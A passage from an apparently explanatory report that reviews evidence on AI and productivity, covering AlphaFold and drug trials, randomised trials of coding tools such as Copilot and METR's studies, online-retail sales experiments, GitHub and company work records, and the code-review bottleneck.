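The 40% rise among AlphaFold users is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of structures submitted stayed flat. Novel structures are only some of those that laboratories submit, and the scientists who adopted AlphaFold may have been the ones whose output was growing anyway.

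### Medicines in trials

It is too early to expect approved drugs from AlphaFold, and Hill and Stein think it is probably too early even for clinical trials. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, including three to six years of laboratory work before the first test in a person. At the midpoints of these ranges, if AI did all the laboratory work instantly, the total would fall from 12.5 years to eight.

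Drugs designed with other AI tools have been in trials for longer. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 75 that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had completed phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients, four of ten succeeded, which is about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few to rule out a large improvement or a small decline. Still, the pattern would make sense if AI has become good at designing molecules that behave well in the body but is no better than people at choosing which protein to target.

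Choosing better drug targets would help more than speeding up laboratory work. If the share of drugs passing phase II rose from 30% to 40%, and success rates in later stages stayed the same, companies would get a third more medicines from the same number of phase II trials. AlphaFold could contribute indirectly, because the papers on neglected proteins may reveal which ones matter in disease.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

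For a few months, economists seemed to have the evidence they wanted on how AI leads to new products. In late 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described an experiment on 1,018 scientists at a large American company, which had supposedly introduced an AI tool for inventing materials to one team after another. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

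In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its research, and asked for it to be withdrawn. The paper's figures still circulate, partly because older articles and slides quote them without mentioning this. They are unreliable even as a rough guide. The paper is not evidence either way on whether AI helps materials scientists.

A real case from the same field suggests caution about using counts to measure discovery. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 that should be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A predicted crystal becomes a material only after someone has made it, measured its properties and found a use for it, and GNoME's list did not speed up those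 steps.

### AI companies' own research

AI should be well suited to AI research, because much of the work is coding and the experiments don't require patients or test tubes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that when its researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. When the task was monitoring training runs, agents succeeded 79% of the time, but when it was writing code to serve models to users, they succeeded only 25% of the time. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

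The success rate doubled in seven months, which is rapid progress, but completing a task is not the same as making a discovery. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them on four tasks of this size. At a success rate of 46%, agents save her about five and a half hours, so she does the same work 1.16 times as fast. If she also needs half an hour to check each of the four results, the speedup falls to 1.10 times.

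The success rate also depends on what people ask for. Researchers learn which jobs agents do well and hand over more of those, which raises the rate even if the agents stay the same. The rate falls if success encourages researchers to hand over harder jobs. Giving each new model the same fixed set of tasks in the same form would avoid both problems.

On the other hand, a calculation of hours saved leaves out work that nobody would have had time for. A researcher with agents might test ten variants of an idea instead of one. Computing power then becomes the limit. If a training run takes three weeks on 10,000 chips, ten runs take 30 weeks on the same chips, however quickly an agent wrote the code. An agent that monitors a run can save time by catching a crash overnight, but it cannot speed up the rest of the run. Choosing which variants to run therefore matters more than it used to.

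Agents also cost enough to matter in Bloom and colleagues' accounting. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Over 230 working days, the median comes to about $550,000 a year. If the researcher's pay is also $550,000, research effort per person has doubled, and she must make discoveries twice as fast to keep research productivity the same. OpenAI's real costs are lower than its list prices, so the required speedup is smaller.

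OpenAI also tracks lines of code, the number of experiments and an index of its models' capabilities. The index comes closest to measuring discovery, but it also rises when the company buys more chips. A cleaner measure would be whether the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling faster since agents began to help.

### Choosing what to study

Some fields lack surprising observations more than they lack computing power or trials. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into stages and conclude that the returns to AI differ between stages and between fields. AlphaFold helps greatly with design, while tools for generating questions have subtler effects. They contrast data-rich biology with physics, which has few anomalies (results that current theories can't explain). Physicists already have more theories of dark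 matter than experiments that can tell them apart. An AI that wrote another thousand would mostly lengthen the list, while a more sensitive detector could eliminate many of them at once.

The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, which summarizes Hao and colleagues' work, similarly links major discoveries to new ways of seeing nature and calls for AI that expands what scientists can sense and test. But individual scientists have little reason to pursue that kind of AI. In Hao and colleagues' data, scientists who used AI were cited more and led projects sooner, and they concentrated in areas where data already existed.

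DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over five decades. At $100,000 each, 150,000 structures would have cost about $15 billion. Most sciences have no collection like that, and building one takes years of measurement before any AI can learn from it.

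## Randomised trials of AI tools at work

Randomised trials avoid the main weakness of the studies of scientists who use AI, which is that those scientists might have published more anyway. Random assignment makes the people who get the tool and those who don't alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded.

Differences can still arise by luck, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range around the result. If they repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the tool's true effect. When the range includes zero, the trial hasn't ruled out that the tool has no effect.

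Most randomised trials of AI at work measure how long tasks take or how many people finish them, but not what the employer earns from the work, so they can't show whether AI increases those earnings. AI also improves so quickly that the tools in a trial are often obsolete by the time the results appear.

### Autocomplete at three companies

In 2022 and 2023, GitHub's Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials that three companies had run to decide whether to adopt it. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a confidence interval of 6% to 46%.

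| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in completed tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | +27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 320 | July – Dec 2023 | +18% | −19% to 55% |
| Unnamed electronics maker | 3,054 | Sept – Oct 2023 | +54% | −30% to 138% |

(The intervals follow from the paper's standard errors. The three samples add up to slightly more than the 4,867 in the combined figure.)

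The 26% gain applies to developers who took up Copilot because their employer offered it. Many ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders months later raised this to 42.5%. If offering the tool raises a whole group's output by 10%, and only 40% of the group accept, those who accepted must have gained 25% on average. A manager who only offers the tool should expect the smaller, group-wide gain.

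Accenture also abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Including that trial's poor data lowers the combined gain to 21%. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the work, but at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a running program) that succeeded fell by 17%.

Salespeople often quote a larger gain, 55%, from a trial that GitHub ran in 2022. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that 35 people completed the trial's only task, building a basic web server, and that the confidence interval for the gain ran from 21% to 89%.

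### Slower work that felt faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so they could not appear more productive with AI by splitting the same work into more pull requests. Between February and June 2025, they worked mostly with Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%.

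The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code. The AI could therefore add little to what they knew and had many opportunities to make mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. With AI, they also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so line counts would have made them look much more productive.

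Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than they would have without it. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

METR (2025) considered its conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" more robust than its conclusion that AI slows developers down. Some of the developers said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt quicker. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which most participants preferred working with Copilot even though it improved neither their speed nor their success.

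If Anthropic's research staff misjudged their reported fourfold gain in the same proportion as the developers in METR's trial, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold, though nobody knows whether people misjudge today's agents as badly. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and in the value of the work. METR considers such surveys useful but flawed, because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

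### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% quicker with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% quicker to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% quicker, with a confidence interval from 15% quicker to 9% slower.

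METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the study's rules. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

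The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so the real gain is likely larger than the measured one. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for this and estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure. But nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks, and the heaviest users of AI may not have taken part at all.

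In the review *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suspect that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or does harm, on old code, which could reconcile the 26% gain with the 19% slowdown. They found no study designed to test this. METR's second trial provides weak evidence against this explanation. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, but their estimated gain was smaller than the returning developers'. The intervals around the two estimates overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

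More recent trials of agents are small or measure something other than speed. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code, and half had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Both used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The agent group produced more accurate websites in less time but did far worse on questions about their own code, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 500 trials. When everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot, the agent group did slightly better, but only because they started with better websites.

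PPC Land, a trade news site, reports a similar result from Anthropic's trial of 52 software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI were only slightly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz about the library, against 67% for those without. Most programmers will still have their agent for the next job, so understanding less may not matter much until the agent makes a mistake they can't recognise.

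*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) reports a much larger trial, held at an Indian IT company in August 2026. The trial randomly assigned 6,806 employees to work for a day with no AI, with a weaker Claude model or with a choice of models that included stronger ones. Employees who don't normally write code always got AI. The company first removed everyone's existing AI tools, and employees learned their group only when they logged in, so they couldn't hold back tasks as METR's developers had.

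The trial also tests whether AI helps employees work out what is wanted before they code. In one half of the day, employees received exact written instructions. In the other, they had to work out the requirements from an interview with a colleague who doesn't program, and Bennett and colleagues predicted that AI would help less there. The main outcome is the score on automatic tests, so even a large effect would not show whether the company's clients would pay for the difference. The trial may also understate AI's abilities, because the researchers dropped every task that the best model could solve alone on its first attempt.

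### Trials that measured sales

Trials with money as the outcome are much rarer. Apart from a randomised trial with start-ups, the best evidence comes from online retail. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments at a large international shopping platform, using the AI of 2023 and 2024. In each, the platform added generative AI to one part of its service and showed the new version to randomly chosen customers or, for the advertisements, applied it to randomly chosen products. Sales data are available for five of the seven.

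| AI feature | Date and sample | Change in sales | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | Sept – Oct 2023, 44,614 customers | +16.3% | 5% to 28% |
| Better translation of searches | May – June 2024, 1.8 million customers | +2.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% |
| Product descriptions | Dec 2023, 4.8 million customers | +2.1% | 0.4% to 3.7% |
| Personalised phone notifications | Dec 2023, 13.7 million customers | +1.6% | −5% to 8% |
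| Titles for Google advertisements | Jan 2024, 1.2 million products | −4.5% | −12% to 3% |

(These intervals, too, follow from the paper's standard errors.)

The chatbot did so well partly because customers without it got only an automatic message saying that no help was available. They spent an average of $1.69, compared with $1.96 for those with the chatbot. In related experiments, customers who could talk to a human agent spent $1.89, and those who got the chatbot first and a human if it failed spent $2.11. The difference between the chatbot and the human agents could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from answering customers at all, which the platform had considered too expensive to do with people.

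The product descriptions followed the same pattern. Among English-speaking customers, sales rose by 6.5% for products that had little or no description, but showed no clear gain for products with fuller ones. The improved search helped customers who wrote in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, which the platform's older translation had handled badly. The AI's advertisement titles, by contrast, replaced titles that sellers had already written to attract attention. The AI had no special training in advertising. It removed popular phrases such as "New Arrival", and the advertisements got fewer views and clicks.

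Where sales rose, they rose because more people bought something, while the average buyer spent about the same as before. With the chatbot, the share of customers who made a purchase rose by 22%. Customers didn't return more products or give worse ratings afterwards, which suggests that the chatbot didn't increase sales by misleading them. Customers with little experience of the platform gained most, which fits the idea that AI mainly helped people find and understand products. Fang and colleagues can't separate this from the effects of livelier writing or novelty.

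For the other two features, the platform's own analysts reported the results without confidence intervals. Live translation raised customers' satisfaction with support by 5.2%. An AI agent that helped sellers contest chargebacks, in which a customer asks for a payment back, raised their success rate by 15%. (Some of that is money moving from customers to sellers, which makes nobody richer overall.)

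Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the features together add about $5 in sales per customer a year. This is probably too high for a typical customer. About half comes from applying the search result to all customers, but that experiment covered three languages that the platform chose because it had served them poorly. Another $1.31 to $1.64 comes from assuming that a customer asks the chatbot for help every two months.

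Profits would also rise by less than sales. At a profit margin of 10%, $5 in sales would be worth 50 cents a year, before the cost of the AI. Some customers may have just bought sooner, or bought from this platform instead of another. If every rival adds a similar chatbot, competition could also remove much of the gain. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two were its consultants.

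### From faster work to higher sales

Counting output would have been a misleading way to judge these retail trials. In the notification experiment, AI wrote nearly 2.7 million different messages, more than a thousand times the roughly 2,000 that staff had written. The share of customers who bought something rose by 3%, but the effect on sales was too small to distinguish from zero. In the advertising experiment, AI rewrote titles for more than 600,000 products, and sales of those products may have fallen.

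Trials of programmers mostly measure how much faster they work, which doesn't show whether their employer earns more. Consider a firm that sells software to veterinary clinics. If it puts a sales chatbot on its website, it can soon tell what the chatbot is worth from how many clinics subscribe. If it gives its programmers an AI tool, the benefit depends on what they do with the time they save. Suppose the tool makes their coding 26% faster, as in the combined result of the Copilot trials, and coding takes up 30% of the firm's hours. By Amdahl's law, the firm as a whole becomes about 7% faster, or between 2% and 10% faster across the confidence interval. It earns more only if the extra work goes into something that clinics will pay for.

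Software companies could measure sales too, but much less easily than a shop can. A shop can show its chatbot to one customer and hide it from the next. Two programmers at Microsoft, one with Copilot and one without, may work on the same product, and no one can tell how much of its revenue each of them earned. The company would have to give the tool to some product teams and not others, and the sample would be small because even a very large company has few products compared with a shop's millions of customers.

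Measuring an effect on sales takes many customers because sales vary so much from one customer to the next. Only about one in 600 people who received a notification bought anything that day. The platform would have needed about 16 times as many customers, or more than 200 million, to establish that a 1.6% rise in sales was real, and the veterinary firm has only 500 customers.

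## Work records: from code written to software shipped and used

A software company can rarely tell from its sales how much one programmer's AI tool contributed, but it can often see whether the programmer's code was released and used. GitHub records the date of every commit, pull request and release in its public projects, and app stores show how many people download or rate the finished software. Some companies also let researchers study their private records. These records cover far more people than most trials do, but developers and companies chose whether to use AI, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

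### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studIed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining public records of their work with Microsoft's internal data on who used which tool. It compared autocomplete, the kind of tool used in the Copilot trials, with two later generations of coding agents. An interactive agent edits files and runs code while the developer watches. An autonomous agent works on a task alone, then submits a pull request.

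They matched each adopter with a developer who had made a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They required activity on the matching date because people often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, when their output would have risen anyway. They chose developers from a year earlier because by 2025 many developers used AI without leaving any public sign of it, and those who really didn't use it may have been less active to begin with. However, if developers in general became busier in 2025 for some other reason, the increase would be wrongly attributed to AI.

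The table shows how much each developer's weekly output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
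| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The last column is the rounded sum of the other three. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures come from people who started in 2025, so the column doesn't describe any one group of developers. Autonomous agents can't issue releases themselves, so they add 34 points to the total for commits and nothing to the total for releases. The comparison is cleaner for interactive agents alone, which multiplied lines of code by more than eight, while releases rose by only a fifth.

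These figures are averages over developers, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. Weighting each quarter of developers by its earlier output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits, well below the 109% in the table.

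The adopters might still have become busier without AI. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two coding tools that contain no AI. Developers who adopted either tool showed a burst of activity that soon faded. The larger lasting effect was a 23% increase in commits among new users of Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if that whole increase came from adopters being in a busy period, most of the 109% increase would remain. The autocomplete result also falls within the range that the Copilot trials found.

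The figures for releases are less certain. To calculate a percentage change, the researchers could include only developers who had issued at least one release in the 11 weeks before adoption, about 12% of those who took up agents. This excludes people who released their first product because AI made it possible. The results also varied by tool. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Anthropic's Claude Code, but the estimate for OpenAI's Codex was close to zero, with a 95% interval from about −8% to 9%. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may have attracted more skilled developers.

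A count of releases also doesn't measure their size. If the veterinary software firm issues a new version every month, and an agent lets it put six improvements into each one instead of three, customers get twice as many improvements but the count stays the same. The count would rise, however, if the firm had to issue four extra versions to fix the agent's mistakes. Quartz (2026) adds that code written today may not ship for weeks or months, so part of the gap between code and releases may be a delay.

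### The elasticity of 0.25

Demirer and colleagues use the same pass-through formula that economists apply to whole economies to explain why the gains shrink. They treat software as a chain of six stages, from lines of code to releases. People must add their own work at each stage, such as checking that a change fits the rest of the program. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far extra output from the previous stage can make up for a shortage of this human work.

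The estimate of σ uses autocomplete alone, because autocomplete helps only with the first stage. The best fit was a σ of 0.25, with a weight of 0.75 on what arrives from the previous stage and 0.25 on people's work. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which the formula turns into 54% more files (the measured gain was 51%). Applying the formula again at each later stage gives 30% more commits (measured 36%), 19% more pull requests (11%), 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%).

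By the same arithmetic, even free and unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is right, the agents must have done more than write code. Demirer and colleagues suggest that agents also help with later stages, for instance by summarising a change for its reviewer. The low σ therefore limits tools that only write code more tightly than agents that can take over some of the later work.

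The estimate is rough, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. The formula uses the same two values at every stage and treats the amount of work people do at the later stages as fixed, although a developer who saves an hour of typing can spend it on testing. The low σ also depends heavily on the steep drop between lines and files. The evidence comes from a single industry, but it is more direct than what Jones and Tonetti had when they set σ at 0.3 for the whole economy.

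### New apps and their users

Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The Chrome Web Store, which offers extensions for Google's browser, went from about 5,000 new items a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026, though its growth began before coding agents arrived. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

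Demirer and colleagues then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly level on Apple's and Google's app stores between 2024 and 2025, and continued to fall in the Chrome store. A larger share of new apps had almost no users. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. In the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

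The new apps may be worse on average, or people may have no more time to look for apps than before. The data can't separate these explanations. A third possibility is that people use no more apps than before but find ones that suit them better. Demirer and colleagues think they can rule this out because the new apps would then have reached at least a modest audience, but that conclusion is too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps reach ten ratings than before, and some of their users may well have found something better than what they had.

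Ratings and downloads are also poor measures of value, especially for free apps. An app that warns 40 people about a dangerous drug interaction may be worth more than a game with 40,000 downloads. The totals also cover only new apps, so they wouldn't change if AI helped a bank repair an app that millions of people already use.

### Finished work in 718 companies

Most commercial software never appears in a public project. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied it with private records from Jellyfish, a company whose product tracks engineering teams' work. The data cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and include code, calendars and task lists from programs such as Jira.

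The firms adopted AI at different times, partly because some took longer with legal approval, security checks and small pilots. If one firm's lawyers approve a coding agent in March and another's in September, researchers can use the second firm's records from the months between to estimate what would have happened at the first without the agent. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It works if the two firms would otherwise have followed similar paths, but not if firms bought agents early because they were about to expand.

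After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and made 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. Earlier assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had much smaller effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. These gains are far below those in the GitHub study, partly because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers don't use the tool.

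Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting "issues" (individual tasks) and "epics" (whole projects or features) in Jira. A team closes an issue once the code is running in the live product. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the results rule out a rise of more than 12%. Teams might have been finishing bigger tasks rather than more tasks, so the researchers trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

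Finished issues could still have risen by as much as 12%, about half the gain in pull requests. A company would welcome finishing 12% more features with the same staff. But finishing more issues doesn't necessarily create more value, since some add features that no customer uses.

Firms could instead have used the gain to do the same work with fewer people, but Chen and Stratton found no sign of this. Their results rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment after firms adopted agents. The estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only falls of more than 13.8%.

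Jellyfish suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on extra testing or on old problems in the code. It also suggests that many companies cautiously give AI low-risk jobs, such as clearing a backlog of minor bugs, instead of the features customers are waiting for.

### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more changes to read. Reviews also took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision and wrote more comments on each one.

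Small increases of this kind can overwhelm a team that was only just keeping up. Suppose a reviewer can do 25 reviews a week. Her colleagues submit 20 pull requests, and 20% of them need a second review, which makes 24 reviews. If agents raise the number of pull requests by 23%, and the share that needs a second review rises to 30%, she faces 32 reviews. The backlog grows by seven a week. After ten weeks, 70 reviews are waiting, and she has to skim, work late or ask her colleagues to write less code.

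People at AI companies describe the same shift. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) reports that the bottleneck in the office of Google Cloud's chief technology officer moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. According to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, review and security do. The same article cites data from the company CircleCI on 28 million automated build and test runs. Activity had risen sharply in the separate copies of projects where developers try out changes, but was flat or falling in the main versions.

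### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

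It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The official measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level. It also includes months in which an engineer produced none.

To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI and kept rising with further use. By April 2026, a typical developer's AI use was associated with about 1.5 times the output they would otherwise have had.

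This leaves a large part of the doubling unexplained. Dividing 44.3 by 1.46, the researchers' exact figure, gives about 30, so their method in effect assumes that output would have risen from 21 to 30 pull requests even for developers who used no AI tools themselves. Pressure from management or changes in how teams worked could have caused that shared rise. AI could also have caused it, because the company introduced AI reviewers that sped up everybody's work, including that of people who wrote their code by hand. The comparison can't separate these causes, because anything that affects all developers in the same month cancels out. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5, if none of the shared rise came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did.

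Even the lower figure is uncertain. By early 2026 the comparison group was down to 36 developers still working without AI, and they were probably unusual. The researchers' simplest model estimated the average effect of adoption at 42%, but two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers think the stricter methods understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but productive people may simply use AI more.

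Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. They worked about one extra day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of their gain. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers produced 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for fixing bugs. The faster growth in bug fixes is hard to interpret because the fixes may have repaired old faults or ones that AI had just introduced.

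At the company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This supports Michels and colleagues' suspicion that AI helps less with old code. However, the newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so the age of the code may not be the whole reason.

The two studies disagree about what makes the gains grow. Among developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, Demirer and colleagues saw the effect rise sharply when Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, and they credit the model more than practice. In the other study, He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, and that AI users gained no clear extra advantage after any of three new models came out. But so few non-users were left for comparison that the researchers could easily have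 missed such an advantage.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April spending came to about $19 per pull request, more than ten times the July figure, but was still a small addition to an engineer's pay.

### Whether AI can do the reviewing

Reviewers may not be able to keep up when developers produce more code. At the same company, developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI.

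| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by AI or other automated tools | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

A person approved about half of all pull requests without comment, the same share as before. Others were approved automatically, with no human reviewer.

The records show no sharp drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written feature with a bug fix than with another feature. These are weak tests because they would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet or a design that will be hard to change in two years. The records also don't include customers, so it is unclear whether doubling the number of merged changes made the product better for them.

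Newer agents that review code could therefore loosen the limit. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a tool used at a later stage loses less of its effect before release, so a modest improvement in reviewing code can increase releases more than a huge improvement in writing it. AI review probably did loosen the limit at the company He and colleagues studied, but the company introduced it for everyone at about the same time, and they can't say how much it contributed.

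The number of pull requests is a poor guide to how much AI review adds, because it can double without any extra code. In a small test, Jellyfish turned on an AI reviewer for 18 of its own engineers, and their pull requests more than doubled. The company says the engineers changed how they shipped code but did not work more or write more of it. It also cautions that more pull requests do not automatically mean more productivity.

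Letting an AI approve changes with no human involved is harder still. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes one company's attempt to find the right level of strictness for an automatic reviewer. If it is too lenient, engineers send it the work they don't want anyone to look at closely, and bugs pile up. If it is too strict, they stop using it after two rejections, so it saves no time.

None of these studies measured whether AI review leads to more finished features or more releases. A company whose teams all use coding agents could test this by giving AI reviewers to a random half of the teams, then comparing closed issues, failures in the live product and the hours people spend reviewing. If the teams with AI reviewers finished more work, review had been limiting output; if they didn't, the limit was something else, perhaps deciding what to build or getting clinics to install the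 new version.

### Software that the records miss

Demirer and colleagues could see only public projects. They used internal GitHub data to check how much this left out, and found that in November 2025 their method identified just 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent. Those people did 73% of their work with the agent in public projects, so the study gives a fairly full picture of them. The other three quarters may work differently, and many of them probably write software that only their employer will use.

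The company studies include private code, but only the work of engineering teams. Coding agents also let people outside these teams make their own tools. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ask in *The Customer Is the Builder* when a customer is better off building a program than buying one. The cost of building includes checking that the program works, moving the data, running and maintaining the program, and the expected cost of failures.

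Suppose one of the veterinary clinics pays $1,200 a year for its appointment software. A receptionist with a coding agent could build a simpler version in 25 hours, which would cost the clinic $750 in wages. Running and maintaining it would cost $600 a year, and a 10% chance each year of losing $3,000 worth of bookings would add $300 a year on average. After two years, the clinic's own version would have cost $2,550, compared with $2,400 for the subscription. After three years, it would be cheaper by $150. If the clinic builds it, app stores won't list a new product and download counts won't rise, so the only visible change will be that the software firm has lost a customer.

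Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build what it needed. The survey did not measure how much money was involved or verify that the replacements worked. In a separate survey of developers, only 18.6% of those who build software for their own organisations said they were replacing a paid supplier. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their own team, which may never have been worth paying anyone for.

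National statistics show no move towards home-made software so far. Its share of American software investment fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while the share of packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But government statisticians value home-made software by what firms pay their developers, so the measured value doesn't change if the same developers build three times as much for the same pay. Software built by staff who aren't developers, such as the receptionist's booking system, may not be counted.

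Software can be built quickly and still not be ready for use. In autumn 2026 an open-source project called the Craft suite set out to replace 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop, Word and Excel. In 12 days its contributors, most of them working with AI, produced 2.6 million lines of code. Its files had more than four million downloads, including automatic updates. But the project's own plans listed the typical program as 50% ready for real work.

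Malo and colleagues propose following individual customers from their first attempt to build a tool until the next subscription renewal date. Such a study would include the hours spent on repairs and the tools that people abandon, which do not appear in a survey taken soon after a tool is built. It could also record how staff use internal tools and whether they would pay to keep them.

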